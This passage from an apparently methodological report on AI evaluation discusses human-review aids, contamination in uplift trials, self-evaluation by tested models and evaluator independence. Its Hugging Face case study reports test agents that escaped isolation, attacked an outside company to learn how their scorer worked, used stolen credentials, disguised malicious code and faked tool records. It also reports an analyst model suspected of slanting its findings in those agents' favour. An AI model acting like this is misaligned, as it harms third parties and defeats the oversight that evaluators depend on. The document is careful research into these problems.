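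Reviewers can combine these methods, for example by recording their own view first, then looking at evidence for each option, and seeing the AI's verdict last. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. The order is therefore worth controlling, and evaluators should report it along with the kind of help.

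### Immediate and lasting effects

AI help that makes reviews more accurate today may still weaken reviewers' own judgement. An AI judge's errors are measured against reviewers' unaided labels, so if reviewers gradually get worse at spotting faults, those labels become less reliable, even though reviewers' scores with AI help still look fine.

A protocol from August 2026, revised in September, separates the two effects. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, developed it for people who check whether claims are true. The protocol randomly assigns them to practise with AI, to practise without it or to do something unrelated. It then uses two measures:

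tool-removal cost = accuracy with the AI now − accuracy without it now

epistemic transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after AI practice − later unaided accuracy after the alternative

The first measure compares how well people judge claims with and without AI, just after they have practised with it. AI access is assigned at random for each claim. Despite its name, this measure shows only what the AI adds at that moment, not whether people have come to depend on it. The second measure comes from a test on new claims a week or two later, so people cannot rely on remembering the old answers.

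In Trattner's hypothetical example, people score 70% on the later test after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after no extra practice. The transfer effect is zero compared with practising alone but ten points compared with not practising. If the AI also adds 20 points while it is available, people do much better with it and learn as much as they would have alone. Trattner calls this "verification on loan", because the extra 20 points disappear when the AI is taken away. A researcher who used only one comparison group could report that practising with AI taught people nothing extra or that it taught them a lot, depending on the group.

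Trattner illustrates the protocol with a study of 552 American adults who checked health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw evidence and gave an initial judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and some practised with sources alone. In a test immediately afterwards, the answer-first group was right 88.6% of the time with the AI and 69.2% without it. The evidence-first group was right 92.1% of the time with the AI and 64.3% without it.

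Losing the AI may have caused those large gaps, but the study cannot establish that, because everyone had the AI for the first four claims but not the last four. Tiredness could have lowered the later scores and widened the gaps, while practice could have raised the scores and narrowed the gaps. The study needed to randomize which claims came with help.

The later test was inconclusive too. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims without AI. The odds of a right answer in the evidence-first group were 0.79 times those in the answer-first group, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to just over 1. Seeing evidence first may have made people somewhat less accurate, or made no difference. The study lacked a group with no extra practice and used different claims at each stage, so it cannot show whether anyone's skill rose or fell. Because the AI was always right, the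 study could not test whether people learned to catch its mistakes. Trattner acknowledges these limits and uses the study to argue for a stricter design.

Other research gives some reason to worry that AI help can weaken people's unaided skills. Trattner describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved secondary-school pupils' results in mathematics practice but lowered their later unaided scores. A version designed to guide pupils avoided most of the harm. In another study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Something else that changed between the two periods may have caused the drop. An experiment on a different decision task found no later loss of skill. None of these studies tested people who evaluate AI systems, so the risk that they would lose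 skill is plausible but unmeasured.

### Whether assisted agreement counts as confirmation

A sceptic can object that a reviewer's agreement with an AI adds nothing if the reviewer has heard the AI's arguments. The AI supplied both the answer and the reasons for believing it, so counting the reviewer as a second opinion counts the AI twice. Recchia and colleagues found that people grew more confident in wrong answers, which supports this objection.

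A reviewer's agreement is evidence that an AI is right if people agree more readily with right answers than with wrong ones, and researchers can measure whether they do. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time about which law a post breaks. If a reviewer accepted everything, their agreement would leave the chance that the AI is right at 80%. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, people given a single suggestion picked the right law 86.7% of the time when the AI was right, and at most 54% accepted its suggestion when it was wrong. At those rates, a reviewer's agreement would raise the chance to at least 87%. With arguments for and against instead of a single suggestion, it would rise to at least 93%.

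Reviewers' agreement with an AI that helped them isn't independent evidence, but it isn't worthless. Evaluators can estimate its value by mixing in cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong, and counting how often reviewers accept the AI's wrong answers. They should also check whether reviewers with the AI's help are more accurate than the AI alone, because otherwise the reviewers have added no accuracy.

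A reviewer can also get evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the AI. If an AI reports a security flaw and the reviewer uses that flaw to break into a test machine, the break-in confirms the report, even if the AI suggested the test. The AI affected only what the reviewer looked at. This works well for checking claims that a fault exists, but much less well for claims that there are none.

The reply is weakest where reviewers cannot check anything themselves and must defer to AI analysts, as investigators of some incidents have had to. Cases with known answers are useful only if they resemble the cases without them, and experts can supply answers only to questions they can settle. For example, reviewers may reject an AI's mistakes about familiar laws but still accept its mistakes about a program that nobody fully understands.

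## Trials with human participants: unplanned use of AI

Human reviewers use AI with the evaluators' permission, but other participants in evaluations may use it when they are supposed to work without it. This matters because many safety claims depend on comparisons between AI and people or, in uplift trials, between people who have AI and people who don't. Evaluators use a human baseline, the performance of people on the same task, to judge how hard the task is.

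Secret AI use makes a human baseline too strong. Suppose experts would score 60% on their own but score 70% because some of them consult a chatbot. A model that scores 65% then seems worse than the experts, although it does better than they would unaided. Secret AI use also distorts baselines that measure time. METR measures time horizons in human working time, so if AI secretly halved the time experts took on every task, the horizons would be half as long as they should be.

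### The arithmetic of contamination

In a randomized trial of AI assistance, contamination occurs when members of the control group, who are supposed to work without AI, use it anyway. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 30% to 50%, a true gain of 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses equally good AI, that group's success rate rises to 35%, and the observed gain is only 15 points.

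Some people in the treatment group may also ignore the AI. If AI helps everyone equally,

observed gain = true gain × (share of treatment group using AI − share of control group using AI)

If 80% of the treatment group and 25% of the control group use AI, a 20-point effect of using AI shrinks to an 11-point difference between the groups. Researchers who know both shares can recover the 20 points by dividing 11 by 0.55, the difference between the shares.

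The formula is too optimistic if the people who break the rule are those who gain most from AI. Suppose AI adds 50 points for a quarter of people and 10 points for the rest, which again averages 20. If the control group's high gainers secretly use AI, the observed gain drops to 7.5 points. Removing them from the analysis may not solve the problem. If they turned to AI because they were struggling, the remaining control group would be unusually able and the gain would still look too small.

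A smaller gain is also harder to detect. If contamination reduces an effect to three quarters of its size, the trial needs about 1.8 times as many people to have the same chance of finding it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose the materials for safety, and nobody made a dangerous virus. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

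The two groups had different resources:

| Resource | Internet group (76 people) | AI group (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, videos, textbooks and research papers | Yes | Yes |
| Forums and social media | Read only | Read only |
| Email and messaging | No | No |
| Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | No | Yes, without safety classifiers |
| Other AI models | No | No |

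All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. This gave both groups the same preparation, but it also taught the control group to use a tool they would later have to avoid.

The researchers blocked AI tools on the participants' study devices and on the network, including the AI summaries that search engines show. They also logged what people did on the devices. Participants were not allowed to research the tasks at home, though the blocks could not enforce that rule. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once and two said occasionally. The other seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four who reported using AI did not change any conclusion. Even if those four and the seven who gave no answer had all used AI as much as the treatment group did,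 the formula suggests this would have hidden only about 14% of the true gain.

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of participants would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

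The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better, so the trial is good evidence against the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for, at least with these models and participants. But it is weak evidence against a doubling of a small chance of success, which could matter a lot if many people tried to make a weapon.

Other measures point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. A combined analysis of the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is less convincing than the planned comparison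 would have been if more people had succeeded.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes the development of a similar study, argues that researchers should concentrate on describing how AI changes what people do rather than on formal tests. Tracking each step does this well and can reveal progress that a count of finished tasks misses. But anyone deciding whether a model's benefit is large enough to justify restricting the model still needs an estimate of that benefit and its uncertainty.

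Poor use of the AI may have diluted the effect more than contamination did. Some people in the AI group hardly used it, and 40% never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Heavier users weren't significantly better at growing cells, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Poor use belongs in the result if the claim is about ordinary novices, but the trial probably gives the AI too little help for a claim about a determined attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It also can't set an upper limit on the effect of models released since.

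AI can appear to help much more in tests on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study of 57 novices in which AI made them about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.4 because the tasks differ. The laboratory tasks also required manual skill, which may be easier to learn from a demonstration. Both groups in the laboratory trial said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model.

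### How often participants use AI

Many studies with human participants take place online, where researchers cannot control people's devices. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of 712,930 submissions.

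They counted a submission as affected if ChatGPT's output answered a question or materially contributed to a response, whether or not the study allowed it. Asking ChatGPT why a page won't load doesn't count because it is help with procedure, but asking which answer is correct does because it gives the worker the answer that the researchers wanted to measure. In 55.1% of the affected submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude or preference, which only the participant could properly provide.

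ChatGPT affected 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%. 21 workers, about 5% of the total, made 64.1% of these submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the affected submissions for payment, almost the same rate as for other submissions. They also approved all 60 submissions that broke an explicit ban on AI and had a payment decision. Approval is therefore almost no evidence that a participant worked unaided.

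The 1% figure is uncertain. It could be too low because it leaves out other AI services, which most of the workers also used, or too high because it covers only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use AI on studies more than other people do. An AI model did the classification, and although it agreed well with human labels, this was checked on only 100 submissions.

If 1% of a control group used AI, a true gain of 20 points would be measured as 19.8. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as the formula predicts. But they also cite one in which assistance made an estimate too high, so researchers can't assume that undisclosed AI use always lowers the estimate.

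The average rate may be a poor guide to AI use in uplift trials, because workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid studies, and uplift trials are often long and well paid. An earlier experiment estimated that about 30% of workers used AI to summarise text, a task that AI does easily.

The study also gives a reason to distrust exit surveys. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study, and an indirect method that concealed individual answers gave 14%. However, about 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% of the weekly users in the main study had used it on a submission. If the two groups are alike, at least 43% of those surveyed had used AI to help with a study. Concealing the answers made little difference, so people may have forgotten occasional use rather than lied about it. Participants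 in the laboratory trial had to remember only eight weeks, so their answers are somewhat more reliable.

The way researchers score the work can also affect how often people seek help. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Prolific workers to write captions for images. They told some that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a graduate student would. Workers with the AI judge used outside tools at nearly twice the rate of the others, a difference of 9.7 percentage points. The study detected outside help mainly through pasted text, which need not come from AI, but answers to a separate question that rewarded honesty also suggested that workers with the AI judge used AI more.

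If this happened in the control group of an uplift trial, and all the help came from AI, a true gain of 20 points would appear as about 16 instead of 18. This estimate is rough because Almog and colleagues studied one short writing task in 2024 and did not stop people from pasting text. Still, researchers who use an AI judge to save money should check whether telling participants about the judge changes how they work.

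### Developers who refuse to work without AI

A strict ban on AI can also lead some people to decline to take part. METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated an experiment on experienced software developers. In the first study, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. For the second, which began in August 2025, METR recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

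Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30–50% of those who joined said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

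Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that enter the trial, but the result doesn't account for tasks that developers hold back. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The average saving is 25%. If the developer submits only the first 70, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10%.

METR found that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. That seems right, but the size of the error is unknown because it depends on how much AI would have helped with tasks nobody submitted. Developers' own estimates of that benefit can't be relied on, since METR's first study found such estimates unreliable.

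Some developers also failed to finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they mostly abandoned the hardest ones, the tasks they did finish would make unaided work look faster than it is, which would again make AI seem less useful. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks where they expect AI to help most, but would be less like their real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to be selective about the tasks they submit, but more of them might refuse to join.

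### Safeguards for randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, recommends recording what participants do instead of relying on what they report. Researchers can use activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings, and should decide in advance what counts as following the rules. For example, they might require people in the treatment group to use the AI on more than 80% of tasks.

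The main analysis should compare participants by assigned group, including those who broke the rules. This intention-to-treat analysis keeps the benefit of random assignment. As a check, researchers can then estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment. In simple cases they do this with a division like the one by 0.55 in the earlier example. The estimate can only be as accurate as the records of who used AI.

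The division also assumes that the assignment affects results only through AI use. According to the guidelines, this assumption can fail if people in the control group work harder to prove that they can manage without AI, or become discouraged and do less. Researchers should therefore measure effort as well as success, and give both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group. If colleagues are likely to share AI output, researchers should assign whole teams to one group or the other.

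Researchers should monitor AI use and dropout in each group during the trial, and decide in advance what levels would lead them to pause or stop it. They should report how many participants they excluded and why, and show the results with and without those participants. The guidelines also suggest offering the control group access to the AI after the study, mainly for fairness, though this may also make people more willing to join and to wait.

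These precautions are sensible, and most come from fields with long experience of randomised trials. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following all of them makes AI trials more accurate. Logs also cannot record tasks that developers never submitted, so researchers should ask separately about refusals and withheld tasks.

Researchers may sometimes do better to let the control group use AI. According to the guidelines, many thresholds for dangerous capability refer to an increase in what people can do but don't specify whether those people already have AI. If a trial is meant to show what a new model adds to existing chatbots, the control group should have those chatbots. This would make it easier to recruit participants and easier for them to follow the rule on AI use, but the result could not show how much AI as a whole has added. Each trial in a series might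 find a small gain while the total grew large, so researchers would also need to keep comparing new models with a fixed baseline.

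## Case reports: the tested model helps to evaluate itself

Sometimes evaluators get help from the model they are evaluating. It may be the best analyst they can get, especially when there is little time before a release. But it brings its own blind spots to the analysis and would be well placed to conceal any misconduct.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

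OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, and the third was from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how far they had to rely on AI to find it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for, about whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

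OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the researchers' private version had more than 100. In return, the researchers could state whether anything important was missing, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

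The visit was planned for two days but became three visits totaling six days, which gave the researchers much more evidence. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers worked out that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and better analysis could not have made up for the missing transcripts. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Allowing for overlap, the researchers then had about 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

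Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens. If the average were two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst

The researchers therefore delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents were copies of Sol. The rest were, as far as the researchers could tell, copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. Sol's filters initially interfered with the analysis, so OpenAI supplied a version without the filters that block hacking material.

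Sol searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or tampering with records. For each stretch of text, it listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of Sol then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions in well over 1,000 pages. The researchers mostly read passages that Sol had picked out, so Sol influenced both what they saw and how they understood it.

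Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about this work. The first is that Sol made mistakes, and they may not have caught all of them. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Both errors went unnoticed for some time. Another error came to light only because OpenAI repeated the work. Sol had traced three of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, while OpenAI's more detailed search of the same transcripts traced six.

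The second is that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had another copy of Sol review the case, and it suggested that the first copy might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. The second copy was clearly a poor check on the first. This resembles AISI's finding that models often describe their own cheating as allowed.

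The third is that Sol might have lied. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect them. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies but are not confident that they would have noticed any. A large deception is less likely because many separate copies of Sol would have had to give compatible accounts, but copies of one model may slant their accounts in the same direction without communicating.

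They reply that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had, and the reading-time estimate supports this. They also concede that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, and they are less confident in these findings than in those from simpler incidents. Their reply justifies using AI, but it does not make any particular finding more reliable or explain why the AI had to be Sol. Giving unredacted transcripts to a competitor's model would probably have raised confidentiality problems.

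### What people checked

The researchers read many of the messages themselves, along with selected parts of many transcripts. Beyond that, the amount of checking varied a lot between findings:

| Finding | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts cover a little over 90% of activity on the message board | Sol traced 100 random messages to their authors | OpenAI had repeated an earlier version of this test on about 300 messages |
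| When each action took place | Scripts written with much help from Sol | OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol's search of the transcripts | Some reading by hand, but no error rate in the account of the method |
| At least 96 transcripts contain faked tool activity | Sol's search and follow-up | The researchers found cases that Sol had missed |
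| How much of the board's traffic served each project | GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model | The researchers did not inspect what context Terra had received |
| How the agents organised themselves into teams | Sol's search of the transcripts | The researchers had no time to read much of the analysis |

The 20 exact times are the best kind of check in the table because they came from records that Sol did not produce. They don't rule out large errors elsewhere, though. In a separate test on about 139,000 known times, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

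Sol's counts also depended on how it interpreted its instructions. It found that at least 20% of agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. Both figures could be reasonable, since they measure slightly different things, but neither is very useful unless the reader knows which criteria were used.

The findings about what happened are stronger than those about what was absent or rare. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead, and anyone with the transcript can confirm this, whether or not they trust Sol. But the researchers also found that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks, and an analyst biased in the agents' favour would tend to report that even if it were false. OpenAI's researchers told the researchers that separate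 monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far. This gives the finding some support, although it came from the developer and the work was unfinished.

Wijk and colleagues suspect that Sol may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which could be another effect of sympathy. The researchers may therefore have overstated the agents' teamwork and understated their deception.

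### Claude and its own tests

Developers also use models this way in routine pre-release testing. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model in February 2026, that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could influence the software meant to measure it. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought its training was unlikely to produce such aims in a dangerous, coherent form and it had found no evidence of them. The second reason is partly circular if Claude had debugged or analysed any of the tests that could have revealed such aims. Anthropic also warned that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.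 It said it was monitoring the risk and developing safeguards, but did not describe any already in place for this purpose.

Some of Anthropic's general procedures help a little. A separate internal team reviewed the findings on dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic counted the highest score any version of the model had achieved. Taking the highest score protects against an unlucky result for one version, but not against a software fault that lowers every version's score. To judge whether Claude could fully replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. Those opinions don't depend on the software Claude debugged, but they all come from inside the company.

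A model can distort its own evaluation without bad intentions. Suppose Claude passes 60 of 100 tasks, and staff ask it to investigate the 40 failures. It finds that ten were due to faulty tests, and repairing these raises the score to 70. Each repair may be correct, but if five of the 60 passes were also due to faulty tests, the right score is 65. Nobody will notice this unless they examine the passes too. People can make the same mistake, but a model that debugs quickly makes it easier to fix many failures without checking the passes.

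An older model from the same developer is a slightly more independent helper than the tested model. According to the online summary *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic used that model as one of several judges of mathematical proofs when it tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 was not marking its own work, but the experiments on AI judges found that models from one family can favour each other's answers, so using an older model removes only part of the problem.

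### Anthropic's research index

Anthropic has also used its own models to measure how much of its research Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

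Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development notes that Anthropic's models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

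The February figure is somewhat reassuring. Less than 1% of the work got the AL4 rating then, so the model that made the ratings could have wrongly rated at most about 1% of the work AL4. If its error rate stayed the same, errors could not explain the rise to 26%.

The error rate may have changed, though. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, so roughly two thirds of it was at AL3, just below the level at which Claude counts as leading the work. If Claude really led 18% of the work and another 72% was at AL3, the published figure would still be 26% if the rating model wrongly promoted one in nine of those AL3 tasks. The records may also have changed, because as Claude does more of the work, it probably writes more of the descriptions of that work. Some human direction may also happen in conversations that leave no record, in which case even a perfect rater would overestimate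 Claude's share.

The large increase is therefore more believable than the exact percentage. Anthropic could test the ratings by asking people who had not seen them to rate a random sample of tasks, particularly those near the line between AL3 and AL4. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators would be well placed to test the ratings because they could ask staff how the work was done.

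### A review that gave AI no vote

AI had a much smaller part in an October 2026 review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The review rated the quality of 19 studies on whether AI systems have properties, such as strategic deception, that could put them beyond human control. It names the models used, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gives the dates of use. The models looked for weaknesses in each study's methods and helped to test whether different judgements would have changed the conclusions. The models did not score the studies; three of the authors rated each one independently and settled differences by majority vote.

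Keeping these models out of the scoring was a sensible precaution, since they were helping to judge evidence about whether models like them are dangerous, but it did not prevent them from influencing the scores. The raters first analysed the studies on their own and then used the models' comments to refine their analyses. Uuk and colleagues admit that they had no strict rule to keep raters from seeing the comments before scoring, and that the comments were a partly shared influence. If a model overlooked or exaggerated a flaw, it could have moved several raters in the same direction, making their agreement look more independent than it was.

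This matters most where the conclusion was close. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible" on the evidence. Stricter scoring would have made that "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues could have measured the models' influence by recording each rater's scores before and after the rater read the comments.

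Three people can properly read nineteen studies. Wijk and colleagues had 1,300 enormous transcripts, so they could not have done most of their counts without AI. But they could have limited the AI's role in their most important conclusions by having people read the supporting passages before seeing Sol's interpretation.

### Checks on an AI analyst

A model from a different developer was not involved in the incident and is less likely to share the tested system's tendencies. The investigators could run both models and read the cases where the models disagree, though this would miss mistakes that both models make. The other developer would have to switch off any filters that block hacking transcripts, as OpenAI did for Sol.

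Investigators can plant errors to measure how much an analyst misses. For example, they could add 50 altered passages, each with a concealed deception, to the transcripts and count how many the analyst reports. If it finds 40, its sensitivity to that kind of deception is about 80%. But investigators can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Sol's first search for deception missed the faked tool activity, and the researchers added a dedicated search only after coming across examples. A deceptive analyst might also recognise the planted cases and report those honestly while hiding real ones.

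People who read a random sample of transcripts without seeing the AI's conclusions can find unexpected problems, and the AI doesn't influence what they notice. But such a sample is small, because at 100 hours per transcript, 20 transcripts would take one person about a year. If 7% of transcripts contained faked activity, there would be about a 23% chance that none of those 20 did. Reading short random passages is faster, but Wijk and colleagues found passages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

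According to Mint, Anthropic's offline monitoring of its own research agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Reading those 50 is a sensible way to catch serious incidents, but people would also need to read some unflagged transcripts to find out what the system misses.

Keeping the raw records lets others repeat the analysis later, perhaps with a better model. When a model debugs its own tests, the developer should also keep the old software and results so that reviewers can see how each change affected the scores. But records are of limited use to outsiders who cannot see them, and they may be incomplete or false. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were missing a small amount of activity, and about 7% contained faked entries. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained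 administrator access to a system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but they could not rule it out. Developers can reduce this risk by continuously copying records to storage that the tested system cannot reach, since a copy made after an incident will include any earlier tampering.

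## What outside evaluators accept from developers

Most outside evaluators depend on the developer for access to its models, records and staff, as did the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Some of what they accept improves their tests, some gives the developer leverage over the evaluators, and a single arrangement can do both.

### Access and influence

METR reports that, for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide for outside assessors on setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. All of this probably made the evaluation more accurate. The guide, for instance, made METR less likely to underestimate Sol by setting up the harness badly.

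Even a technical guide can bias a result, though. A developer hoping for a low score on a dangerous ability could recommend a setup that doesn't suit the model. Evaluators can guard against this by also running their own harness.

Evaluators also need time, and developers often give them too little. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four, although AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

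A short deadline weakens a test but gives the developer no say over the conclusions. A developer gains more influence if it pays the evaluator, chooses what the evaluator studies and whom it interviews, or reviews the report before publication. An evaluator's hope of another invitation or a job can also give the developer influence, even if nobody mentions it.

One way to tell whether a developer has a hold over an evaluator is to ask what the evaluator would lose by publishing an unwelcome result. An evaluator that relies on a free account could lose its access, because the developer can close the account. Giving the evaluator all the computing time it needs at the start of the test removes that risk.

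The free computing METR receives from AI companies improves its tests, but it also supports METR's other work, which makes it a benefit METR could lose. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Donors could pay for the tokens, but METR can get access to an unreleased model only from its developer.

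Here too, the help should match the claim. The claim that an outside evaluator found no serious danger presupposes that the evaluator could see the relevant evidence and could have published the opposite finding. Giving the evaluator access is therefore proper help, but if the developer could have prevented publication, the claim is weaker, even if every measurement is correct.

### METR's note on independence

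METR discloses at the start of its Sol report that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In a footnote, METR describes an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look for confidential information and would not judge conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. It was also free to publish any part that depended only on information that is now public.

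OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still considers such work a good way to develop outside evaluation before anyone sets up a formal system. It also thinks it is very reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets.

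The report's most important conclusion, that Sol could not fully automate AI research, rested partly on benchmark scores METR got from OpenAI. If those scores were not public, OpenAI had the right to block the conclusion. It had little reason to, because the conclusion was reassuring, so the fact that it didn't is weak evidence of how it would treat an alarming one.

A right to block reports distorts the public record more than it distorts any single report. Suppose evaluators carry out ten evaluations on these terms and find a serious danger in three. If developers block two of those three reports, and nobody knows the evaluations took place, the public sees eight reports, one of which describes a serious danger. The rate of serious danger appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%, even though all eight reports are accurate. Developers could largely prevent this by announcing every evaluation when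 it starts, because a missing report would then be a warning.

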